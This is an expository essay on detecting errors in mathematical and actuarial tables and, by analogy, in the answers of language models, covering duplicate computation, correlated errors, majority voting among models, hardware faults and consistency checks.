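The British government used the table to price the annuities it sold, and lost money because the buyers lived longer than the table predicted. John Finlaison, whom it paid to prepare better tables, put the loss at about £95,000 a year, assuming that the last annuitant would die in sixty years and that interest would stay at 4½ per cent. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Lord Althorp defended this estimate in March 1828 and dismissed a figure of £100,000 a week as a great exaggeration, and another member,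 Hudson Gurney, answered that such calculations always turned out "not worth a straw".

The Equitable Society's life insurance did not suffer in this way. A member called Monck explained in the same debate that an insurer pays when a customer dies, but a seller of annuities pays until the customer dies. If people live longer than the table predicts, the insurer collects premiums for longer and gains, while the annuity seller loses. The Equitable therefore had little reason to complain about an error that gave it a safety margin, even though the same error steadily lost the Treasury money.

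The government had received warnings about its annuity tables. Hansard records that in April 1828 Alderman Waithman presented a petition from Moses Wing, who had written to the Chancellor of the Exchequer in May 1819. Wing had calculated losses of 8 to 24 per cent on various annuities, and a loss of £2,691,200 where buyers had handed over £12 million of government stock. The Chancellor replied that a change was not expedient and that new tables would be very difficult to compute. In a second reply, in 1825, the government admitted that the tables were inaccurate. The loss figures come from a petitioner with a grievance, but the admission strongly suggests that the government knew about the errors.

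Checking the arithmetic could not have revealed this fault, because a second computer with the same life table would have reached the same prices. Someone had to compare the predicted deaths with the actual ones. William Morgan of the Equitable made such a comparison in 1800, according to the 1842 edition of the Encyclopedia Britannica. He used thirty years of the Society's experience to give the ratio of its members' mortality to the Northampton figures for each decade of age.

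Comparing a table with observation catches wrong data and wrong assumptions, but it is poor at finding small blunders. If a table predicts 30 deaths a year among 1,000 people, chance will often move the total by five or six, so one year's deaths could not reveal a rate that was 10 per cent too high. The comparison is also slow for annuities, since the evidence comes only as customers die.

Astronomers could test their tables much sooner, because they could observe the moon on any clear night. According to Lardner, the *Nautical Almanac* used Tobias Mayer's lunar tables for only ten years before changing to Charles Mason's in 1776, and Burckhardt's tables replaced J. T. Bürg's 1806 tables in 1812. Astronomers replaced the old tables because theory and observations had improved, however correct the arithmetic was.

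A life table that is correct when new can become wrong as death rates change. In the March 1828 debate J. C. Herries told the Commons that yearly deaths in Great Britain had fallen in forty years from one person in 40 to one in 56. More than a century later, *The Savings Bank Annuities (Tables) Order, 1955* replaced tables based on deaths among the government's annuitants between 1900 and 1920, because annuitants were now living considerably longer. The old tables had allowed for further falls in death rates, but not enough, and by law the sale of annuities had to cost the Exchequer nothing.

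## When does agreement between sources count as evidence?

Differencing and identities are ways to find errors within one table. Table-makers also had two people calculate the same numbers separately and compared the results. This works even for a factor table, which differencing cannot check. It relies on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake, but sometimes they did.

### Duplicate computing

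Gaspard de Prony directed the French government's recalculation of the 1790s, and Lardner describes how he divided up the work. Half a dozen leading mathematicians chose the formulas, eight or ten others turned these into starting numbers, and the computers filled in the tables. At least two computers worked out each number separately, and Prony accepted it if their results matched. Yet on many occasions three or more computers returned the same wrong number.

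Lardner's most detailed case concerns the star χ Cephei. Two people had separately calculated the positions of the stars in the Astronomical Society's catalogue, and William Stratford, who ran the *Nautical Almanac*, had compared their work. Francis Baily later noticed an inconsistency and suspected an error in this star's right ascension (its east–west position in the sky). The two original figures agreed in every digit, and Baily got the same result when he recalculated the position. He found the mistake, which he and both of the original calculators had made, only when he went through the work a second time.

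Lardner was campaigning for a machine, so these are probably the most striking cases available. But shared mistakes are easy to explain. A long calculation has awkward steps, such as a correction that must be subtracted when all the others are added, and everyone who uses the same method faces them. Prony's computers may also have started from the same numbers, in which case a mistake in those would have reached all of them.

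Two computers can also agree because they copy each other's work. Mary Croarken describes a case in a talk printed in *Resurrection*, the bulletin of the Computer Conservation Society. Nevil Maskelyne gave each month of the *Nautical Almanac* to two computers, who worked at home and posted their results to Greenwich. A comparer checked one set against the other. In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchens noticed that the tables from Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins were too similar to have been computed independently. Both men lived in London and went to the same coffee house, and they had been copying from each other. Maskelyne dismissed them and from then on tried to pair computers who lived far apart.

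Hitchens could catch them because two people working separately make different mistakes, so a complete lack of disagreement was suspicious.

Maskelyne had a better arrangement for the moon's position. One person calculated it for noon each day and the other, called the anti-computer, for midnight, so neither could copy the other's answers. The comparer merged the two lists and took "six differences", which presumably means differences up to the sixth order. Merging also exposed a constant error, which differencing one person's list would miss. If one person's figures were all one unit too high, every other entry in the merged list would be too high, and the errors in the sixth differences would alternate between +32 and −32 units.

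If both people had made the same constant error, the merged list would still have looked smooth. The comparer therefore also calculated some typical values separately, and Maskelyne compared each year's almanac with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*. According to Croarken, the *Nautical Almanac* had a strong reputation for accuracy during Maskelyne's lifetime. Baker and colleagues add that the work seems to have suffered after his death.

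Comparing Taylor's tables with the unpublished French manuscript exposed the nineteen errors. This was duplicate computing at its best, because the two works were independent. If the manuscript also had nineteen errors, and both sets were scattered at random over 648,000 entries, the chance that even one entry was wrong in both would be about one in 1,800. The real chance was somewhat higher, because forgotten carries are more likely in some sums than in others, but the comparison would still have missed very few errors.

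### The arithmetic

Suppose two sources answer the same 10,000 questions and each gets 1,000 wrong. When both are wrong on the same question, they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. How strongly their agreement supports an answer then depends on how often both are wrong on the same question.

| Relation between the sources | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Errors of the first source that the comparison exposes |
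|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 8,100 | 60 | 0.7% | 940 |
| Each is wrong in 70% of the cases where the other is | 8,700 | 420 | 4.6% | 580 |
| One copies the other | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |

In general, let p be the chance that each source is wrong, c the chance that the second is wrong when the first is, and s the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is

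pcs / (1 − 2p + pc + pcs).

The sources in the table agree on 82 per cent of the questions when their errors are independent, 91 per cent in the middle case, and 100 per cent when one copies the other. So two sources that rarely disagree may be very accurate or may be making the same mistakes, and we cannot tell which from the rate of agreement.

The chance s that two wrong answers match depends on the kind of answer and the cause of the errors. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so s is 1. Two random slips in a seven-figure logarithm would hardly ever match, so s is close to 0. But if two people forget the same carry, they get the same seven figures, and s is close to 1 even for a long number.

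The chance c can be high even if the sources are unconnected, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and each source gets half of those wrong and all the easy ones right. Each source is then wrong on 10 per cent of all questions. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of them. Instead, both are wrong on a quarter of the hard questions, which is 5 per cent of the total. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is therefore 3.4 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent under independence. Shared difficulty may be the whole explanation for χ Cephei.

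### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest measurement of s for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since correct answers always agree. On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

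A Google model and one from the company Writer, both on Stanford's leaderboard, missed the same questions on more than a fifth of the test, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. By the reasoning Babbage applied to the Chinese logarithms, they almost certainly have a common origin.

Models from the same company agreed somewhat more in their errors, but accuracy made a larger difference. On Stanford's leaderboard, the fitted rate of shared wrong answers is about 60 per cent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. Part of the effect of accuracy may be due to the questions, since good models miss only a few, and those few may have an especially tempting wrong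 option or a mistake in the answer key. Either way, a user who consults two of the best models gets a less independent second opinion than they might expect from two different companies.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the errors of 15 models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.46 on a mix of mostly easy tests. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the models always fail together. For two sources that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, 0.46 corresponds to a c of about 52 per cent. With s at 60 per cent, about 3.5 per cent of their agreed answers would be wrong. That is much lower than the 10 per cent error rate of one source, but about five times what it would be if their errors were independent.

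Agreement between AI models seems at first to be even weaker evidence when they make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to one oracle with some noise.

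The comparison with people is doubtful, because Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people forecast coin tosses by each naming random probabilities between 0 and 1, they share no information, yet their errors measured this way have a correlation of 0.75. Human forecasters answering the same 568 questions might well have had error correlations nearly as high as the models did.

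The same study has better evidence, which is that all three models were biased in the same direction. They overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so the mean of their three estimates would still be about 11 points too high.

### What a vote adds

Users often poll several models and take the most common answer. The classical argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added. For voters with correlated errors, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N of them are worth:

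N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. That paper uses it for repeated attempts by a single model, but it applies equally to different models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, for ten language models judging other systems' answers. It was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. However many judges of the same kind were added, the panel would never be worth more than 1/0.21, or just under five, independent judges. Errors were even more strongly correlated among accurate judges from the leading companies. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons between systems, treating the judges as independent made one system look significantly better than another when a corrected analysis did not.

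The formula is limited because it uses only correlations between pairs of sources. Suppose three sources are each wrong half the time, and on every question either exactly one of them is wrong or all three are, with the four possibilities equally likely. Any two of them are then independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if they were fully independent. Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails, and finds that they underestimate it in practice. In the largest test, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent. Voting cannot correct an answer that every model gets wrong, though 17 is a small number and some of those problems may have faulty answer keys.

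In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, though this figure exaggerates the agreement if it includes questions that only one or two models missed. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

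Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The vote scored almost ten points higher than the average model, which scored 0.746, and it beat 11 of the 15 models, so it was a good choice for anyone who did not know which model was best. But 15 independent models with that average accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time, far more often than these models did.

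A unanimous answer was stronger evidence than a bare majority. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they had all chosen the same wrong option on each of those five, their unanimous answers would have been right 95% of the time, compared with about 90% for the best model over the whole test. But the models were unanimous on at most a third of the questions, presumably the easy ones.

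Similarly, *SLMJury* (2026) tested every panel of three drawn from its five best small models on marking answers right or wrong. The best panel was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than its best member alone. In contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that consensus among separately trained models can select correct answers better than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning, but that this depends on the models' errors being sufficiently unrelated.

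### What disagreement is worth

If two sources give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. This is true even if the sources share some errors, so shared errors make disagreements rarer but no less informative. Deciding which source to doubt is harder.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It collected unpublished problems that specialists in theoretical physics had already solved, with numerical answers that nobody could guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to write and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than three dollars each.

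Astra's first score was lower because the organisers had marked it wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the specialists who had set those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. This is much stronger evidence than if the specialists had only changed their minds, because they had identified particular mistakes.

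When a model disagrees with the answer key, which one is more likely to be wrong depends only on how often each errs. Suppose that the key is wrong on 10 per cent of problems and the model on 2 per cent, independently. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the key about 84 per cent of the time. In a smaller example from the Colombian benchmark, one of the hardest questions, which only one model in 15 got right, included an option reading "thirty percent (10%)".

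In *TheoPhysEval*, though, the organisers re-examined only answers that differed from the key, so any error shared by Astra and a specialist would still count as a success. This probably didn't happen often, because the answers were numbers and two different mistakes would hardly ever produce the same one. It could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula in a published paper, as so many table-makers relied on Vlacq. Some of the specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes the two sources less independent than they look.

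Comparing models can pick out doubtful answers when there is no answer key. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first one's answer and measured how low a probability it gave each word. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, this measure picked out wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

However, models may agree on an answer that is still quite likely to be wrong. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied groups of models used in place of human users to estimate differences in how people would respond. Given a random valid estimate and a random invalid one, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87 per cent of the time, so disagreement is a good way to rank estimates by risk. But 63.7 per cent of all the estimates that reached a definite result were invalid. Setting aside the fifth with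 the most disagreement only reduced this to 54.8 per cent, so anyone who accepted the rest would have accepted more invalid estimates than valid ones.

### What makes a second source independent?

Software engineers ran into the same difficulty as Prony. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and each result is chosen by a vote among the versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that separately written versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and similar patterns of reasoning among the programmers, none of which requires contact between them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and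 found that combining their versions improved reliability on average over a single program, so partial independence is still useful.

*TheoPhysEval* shows some of the same causes in language models. One problem concerned a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solved a similar case in five dimensions. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, made by different companies, both took formulas from that paper without adapting them. Without web access, three of the models took the same tempting shortcut, calculating lengths where the problem called for areas.

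The question can also be a shared source of error. Chandra and colleagues discovered after the final runs that two of their problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, and they had to widen the answer key to allow for the different readings. If several models interpret an ambiguous question in the same unintended way, they will agree on an answer to the wrong question. Rewording the question for the second source guards against this better than adding a third source.

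It is harder to tell from the outside which models fail separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests two ways of predicting this for 38 models. The first, how much the models' answers to open-ended prompts differed in meaning, was almost useless by itself. The second was how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, which shows how many text patterns they share. Pairs that shared fewer patterns failed together less on ten unrelated tests. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

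Checking a number with a different method is therefore safer than checking it with a different model. Lardner thought separate computation far more decisive when the two people computing used different methods, and Maskelyne's comparer recalculated some values for the same reason. For a number from a language model, the second source could be a short program that calculates it another way, an original document, or a colleague who works out an answer before seeing the model's.

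If the second source has to be another model, the user can measure c on questions with known answers. If each model is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, 200 questions are enough for a rough estimate. The first model will miss about 20 of them. If the second model misses two of those 20, the errors look independent. If it misses 14, the pair belongs in the middle row of the table. The questions have to resemble the ones the user cares about, because models that make independent errors on arithmetic may still miss the same questions on law.

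## Did machine computation make checking unnecessary?

Most errors in printed tables came from forgotten carries, loose type and copyists who trusted their sources, and Lardner thought machinery could remove them all. After describing how the *Nautical Almanac* had twice printed a faulty correction to an error in Taylor's tables, he wrote in 1834 that only the "mechanical fabrication of tables" could make such errors impossible. He meant Babbage's Difference Engine, which was designed to calculate tables by addition from a few starting differences and print them.

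### What the Difference Engine could rule out

The design had seven columns of eighteen number wheels, one column for the table entry and six for its differences. Taylor's computers, who made so many mistakes in carrying, had to remember each carry, but in this design a catch recorded it. When a wheel passed from 9 to 0, it released a catch on the wheel to its left, and in the next quarter-turn a revolving finger reset the catch and advanced that wheel by one. Lardner called the released catch a memorandum of a carry still to be made.

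Babbage's engine was designed to print tables without a compositor. The wheels that showed an entry would also move steel punches into place to stamp the digits into a copper plate, from which printers could cast as many stereotype plates as they liked. Extra parts would push a wheel back if it was slightly out of place and lock the machine if it was badly out of place, so Lardner expected the engine to "either calculate rightly, or not at all". A Royal Society committee agreed in 1829, but it was judging a design from drawings and finished parts, and Babbage never completed the engine.

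Even a perfect adder and printer would have prevented only some of the errors that table-makers actually made.

| Error | Would the engine have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Taylor's forgotten and needless carries | Yes |
| Pieces of type that changed places or turned over | Yes |
| Vlacq's last-figure errors, from working to only twelve places | Only with enough spare places |
| The first pages of the *Opus Palatinum*, calculated from ten-place sines | No |
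| Moore's extra leap day in 1800 | No |
| The Northampton table's death rates | No |

The last two rows were probably the costliest, yet the engine would have printed both tables beautifully.

People also had to set the starting differences by hand, on as many as 126 wheels, and adjust them as the work went on. If an operator making a table of logarithms started such a machine at 10,000 and treated the second differences as constant, the machine's logarithm of 10,100 would be 1.4 units too low in the seventh decimal place, even though every addition was correct. The design included a bell to warn the operator when a difference needed changing.

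Lardner suggested calculating one late entry separately, as table-makers did with key values, though he thought it almost superfluous. If the result matched the printed entry, all the additions since the last adjustment by hand had to be right. The check would miss a faulty punch stroke, which spoils one printed digit but none after it, and a wrong formula if the person checking used the same one.

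Correct early entries are weak evidence that the rest of a table is correct. Babbage could arrange the finished part of his Difference Engine so that it changed its rule partway through a table. Set to 99,999,995, it counted up by ones at first, then jumped to 100,010,002 and 100,030,003. Someone who had watched it count from 1 would have seen a hundred million correct answers in a row before the jump. Babbage could predict the jump only because he understood the mechanism.

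Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm printer, read Lardner's article and built a working difference engine with his son Edvard. They finished it in 1853. An American observatory bought it, and the British government paid for a copy, which the General Register Office used for parts of its English Life Table of 1864. William Farr, who directed that work, found that the machine needed constant attention. Clerks had to insert the differences at the right points and check the results, and someone had to fix the mechanism when it went wrong.

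### Machines that checked tables

In the twentieth century, table-makers used machines for checking as well as computing. L. J. Comrie, who set the working limits for rounding in differences, published a paper on obtaining high-order differences with an ordinary bookkeeping machine. Milton Abramowitz, of the US National Bureau of Standards, saw the paper and asked a colleague, Everett Yowell, to do something similar on a punched-card accounting machine. Gertrude Blanch, also of the bureau, presented the result at a conference in 1948, and IBM's *Proceedings Scientific Computation Forum 1948* (1950) includes the wiring.

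The machine stored the latest entry and its first five differences. Adding these six numbers gives the next entry if the sixth difference is zero. The machine then read the next entry, subtracted this sum and printed the remainder, which is the sixth difference. For example, after the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the latest entry is 16, the latest first difference is 7 and the second difference is 2, which add up to 25. If the next card has 25, the remainder is 0. If it has 26, the remainder is 1, and the checker knows to look there for an error.

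Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a faster method, using another IBM machine that differenced about 1,500 entries an hour. At that rate a table of 100,000 entries takes 67 hours, whereas a clerk would need about 28 working weeks to take the first four orders of differences by hand. Verzuh's machine also rebuilt each entry from the differences it had calculated, and an accounting machine printed an asterisk wherever the rebuilt entry did not match the original. An asterisk therefore meant that the checking machine had made an error, while irregular differences without an asterisk meant that the table was wrong.

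Nobody at the conference thought this made proof-reading unnecessary. Abramowitz reported that a typewriter driven by punched cards had made one error in 35,000 ten-digit numbers. That is almost exactly the error rate of Taylor's tables of 1792, although one error is too few to establish a rate. Abramowitz wanted a machine that could read the typed page back. Wallace Eckert of IBM replied that someone could instead punch the figures onto cards again from the published page. He added that people should look at a printed copy anyway, because the printing could be bad even if the plates were perfect.

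The astronomer Paul Herget pointed out a weakness in Yowell's wiring. The machine worked in cycles of eight steps for each entry, and if it ever slipped by one step, it would stay out of phase with its cards and spoil all the differences that followed.

### The same fault in every copy

Arithmetic errors became so rare with electronic computers that most users stopped worrying about them. One famous exception came from a faulty table inside a processor. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) on several computers. The results from a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor disagreed with his other figures. After spending months ruling out other causes, Nicely reported in October that the chip itself divided incorrectly. Its value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 was wrong after the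 eighth significant digit.

The Pentium divided using a table of 1,066 entries built into the chip. According to Intel, a program that copied the table into the design left out five of them, and a division that needed a missing entry could be slightly wrong. For example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374. Anyone could find the error by multiplying back, since the chip's answer times 3,145,727 is 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

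Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM, which made different assumptions about the numbers people divide, thought it could happen once every 24 days. All Pentiums of that design gave the same wrong answers, so repeating a calculation on a second one would not have revealed the error. Nicely could trace the fault because he also had processors of other kinds. Intel eventually offered replacements to all owners and set aside $475 million for the cost.

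A wrong formula in a reference book spreads in the same way, because every program based on it repeats the mistake. *Errata for the 32nd edition of Standard Mathematical Tables and Formulae*, a list dated August 2017, has 29 entries, and 28 of them include thanks to a reader who reported the mistake. About half correct formulas, and only four correct a single printed number. The book gave Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, as 6.022142, without the factor of 10²³. That error would have misled few chemists. Less obvious errors included a table of Catalan numbers, which count certain arrangements, with the right values beside the wrong arguments, and a row of standard deviations labelled "variance".

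One of the faulty formulas gives the variance of a total made up of a random number of random amounts, such as a shop's daily takings. If N is the number of customers and X is what each one spends, the variance is

μ_N σ_X² + μ_X² σ_N²,

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The book left out the square on μ_X. Suppose a shop has 100 customers a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and they spend £20 on average, with a standard deviation of £5. The standard deviation of the takings is £206, but the book's formula gives £67. A computer would do the arithmetic perfectly and get £67 every time. Someone who did not know the right formula could still catch the mistake by working in pence. The answer should then be 100 times as large, about 6,700, but the book's formula gives about 5,000.

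Software and reference works can also check each other. The *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* is the online successor to a handbook that Abramowitz co-edited. In 2022 André Greiner-Petter and colleagues reported translating its formulas automatically for Maple and Mathematica, two programs that manipulate formulas as well as numbers, and testing whether the two sides of each equation agreed. They found errors in both the library and the software, so neither could be assumed correct when checking the other.

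### Processors that go wrong without warning

A manufacturing defect can make one processor among thousands of identical ones occasionally return a wrong result without crashing or showing an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that it affects about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres, ranging from 318 to 1,857 depending on the type of machine. They treat these as minimum figures because their tests miss some defective chips. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a similar rate at Meta, about one machine in a thousand.

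Each processor known to be defective at Google typically produced a wrong output about once per 1,200 hours of checking, or once in seven weeks. The rate for defective AI chips was similar. The owner of one computer can reasonably ignore such odds, but Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips. At Google's rates, about 16 of them would be defective, and together they would produce a wrong result every three days or so. Meta estimates that large training runs have one such error every one to two weeks. Visible failures are far more common. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

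Testing chips before use finds few of the defective ones. On one type of machine, Google's pre-use tests found only 12 per cent of them. Monitoring for suspicious events found 49 per cent, further tests during service 29 per cent, and checks that programmers had built into their own software the remaining 10 per cent. Google sent some defective chips back to their makers for analysis, and in 36 per cent of those cases the makers could not reproduce any fault. Mitra and colleagues add that the makers and the data-centre companies sometimes use very similar tests. When they do, passing the second set of tests adds little evidence that a chip is sound.

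Running everything twice on different chips would catch most of these errors but double the computation. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a safeguard that needs less computation. It adds checksums to the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers), the main operation in training an AI model. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Adding the rows of the first matrix gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the second matrix gives (62, 72). These numbers should match the column totals of the answer, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If the chip had returned 41 instead of 43, the first total would have been 60, which doesn't match. For a matrix with a thousand rows, the check adds one more row, or about a tenth of a per cent more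 work.

### The Gerbicz check

Volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) look for primes that are one less than a power of two. Each test is a chain of millions of squarings, and a mistake in one ruins all that follow. The wiki page *Double check* lists overheated processors, bad memory chips and cosmic rays among the causes. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the historical error rate at about 1.5 per cent for tests that seemed to run normally and about 50 per cent for those that reported a serious error. GIMPS therefore ran every test twice, usually about eight years apart, and accepted a result only when two runs matched.

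In 2018 it adopted a check devised by Robert Gerbicz, which uses the chain's own intermediate values. A small case shows how it works. To test 127, which is 2⁷ − 1, the computer starts from 3 and squares seven times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 127. *PRP test for Mersenne numbers* gives the chain:

3, 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124, 9

If 127 is prime, the last number must be 9, and it is. For a composite number, the last number is almost always something else. The check on the first six squarings has four steps.

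1. Save every second value: 3, 81, 71 and 124. Each should be the one before it squared twice.
2. Multiply all the saved values except the first. The remainder of 81 × 71 × 124 is 19.
3. Multiply all the saved values except the last. The remainder of 3 × 81 × 71 is 108.
4. Square that result twice. The remainder of 108² is 107, and the remainder of 107² is 19, which matches step 2.

They match because squaring a product gives the same result as squaring each factor and multiplying the squares. Two squarings therefore test three links in the chain at once, whereas recomputing those links would take six.

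If the third squaring gives 85 instead of 84 and every later step is correct, the chain continues 113, 69, 62, 34, and the computer wrongly reports that 127 is not prime. The saved values are now 3, 81, 113 and 62. Modulo 127, the last three multiply to 50, while the first three multiply to 27, which becomes 73 when squared twice. These results differ, so the check catches the error. With a number as small as 127, a wrong chain could pass by luck about once in a hundred times, but with numbers of millions of digits the chance is negligible.

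*On the Gerbicz error check* gives realistic settings for a chain of about 40 million squarings. The computer saves every thousandth value and runs a check after every thousand saved values, or once every million squarings. The check takes about 1,000 squarings and 1,000 multiplications, so it adds about 0.2 per cent to the work. If it fails, the computer goes back at most a million squarings.

The Gerbicz check can't detect a mistake that affects the whole chain consistently. If a bug made the computer divide by 125 instead of 127 throughout, both products would come to 56 and the check would pass, although the chain would end on 86. GIMPS therefore kept running every test twice, even though it considered the checked results more than 99.999 per cent reliable, until its software began to produce certificates in 2020. *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme* (Li and Gallot, 2022)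 extends the certificate method to other kinds of prime, and reports that it doubled the output of PrimeGrid, another volunteer search, because nobody had to repeat the tests.

When GIMPS did repeat its older tests, it also guarded against bugs by shifting the starting number by a random amount, so that the multiplication routines worked on completely different data in each run. This precaution failed once, when a bug in version 17 spoiled the tests of exponents above 4,194,304 whenever the shift was not zero. A forgotten carry spoiled at most a handful of Taylor's entries, but this bug affected every volunteer who used version 17 for such a test, however good their hardware was. Automation had made random slips rare, but a single fault could now recur wherever the program ran. When a test indicates a new prime, GIMPS must confirm it with different software on a different type of processor,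 as *Triple check* explains.

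## What plays the part of differencing for AI outputs?

Differencing works because the entries in a table constrain one another. Someone using a language model has usually asked one question and received one answer, so there is nothing to compare it with. But they can ask related questions, whose true answers also constrain one another, and check the model's answers for contradictions.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this idea a general form. They wanted to test systems that outperform people, whose individual decisions nobody can reliably mark. The checker looks for a relation P between several questions x₁, x₂, … that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, the test is whether

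P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. Differencing has the same form: if the arguments are equally spaced, the high differences should be small. Software engineers have used such tests since the 1990s and call them metamorphic testing.

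A single contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Finding no contradiction proves much less, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess suits this kind of test because its rules supply exact relations. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change its correct rating. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 200,000 random positions of this kind, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68 per cent and recommended a move. After Black made that move, the estimate fell to zero.

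A program that evolved chess positions to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A clerk can difference every entry in a table, but nobody can test every chess position, so a random sample with a low failure rate may still miss some bad cases.

The forecasting tests used two OpenAI models of the time and 380 questions about future events, in 1,220 variants. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than a set amount.

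| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall over time, and the 100-metre record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 looks much worse on the last rule than on the others, but the limits for failure differ. On the first two rules, a gap of more than 20 percentage points counts as a failure. On the last, Fluri and colleagues applied the limit to the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 4 points counts as a failure.

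In the legal tests, a model predicted whether each of 500 cases involved a violation of human rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of its findings of no violation, but only 7 per cent of its findings of a violation. GPT-3.5-turbo also made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, and then about versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5 per cent), it denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. This failure rate is low, but a model that denied bail to everybody would have a rate of zero.

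### Three forecasts that cannot all be right

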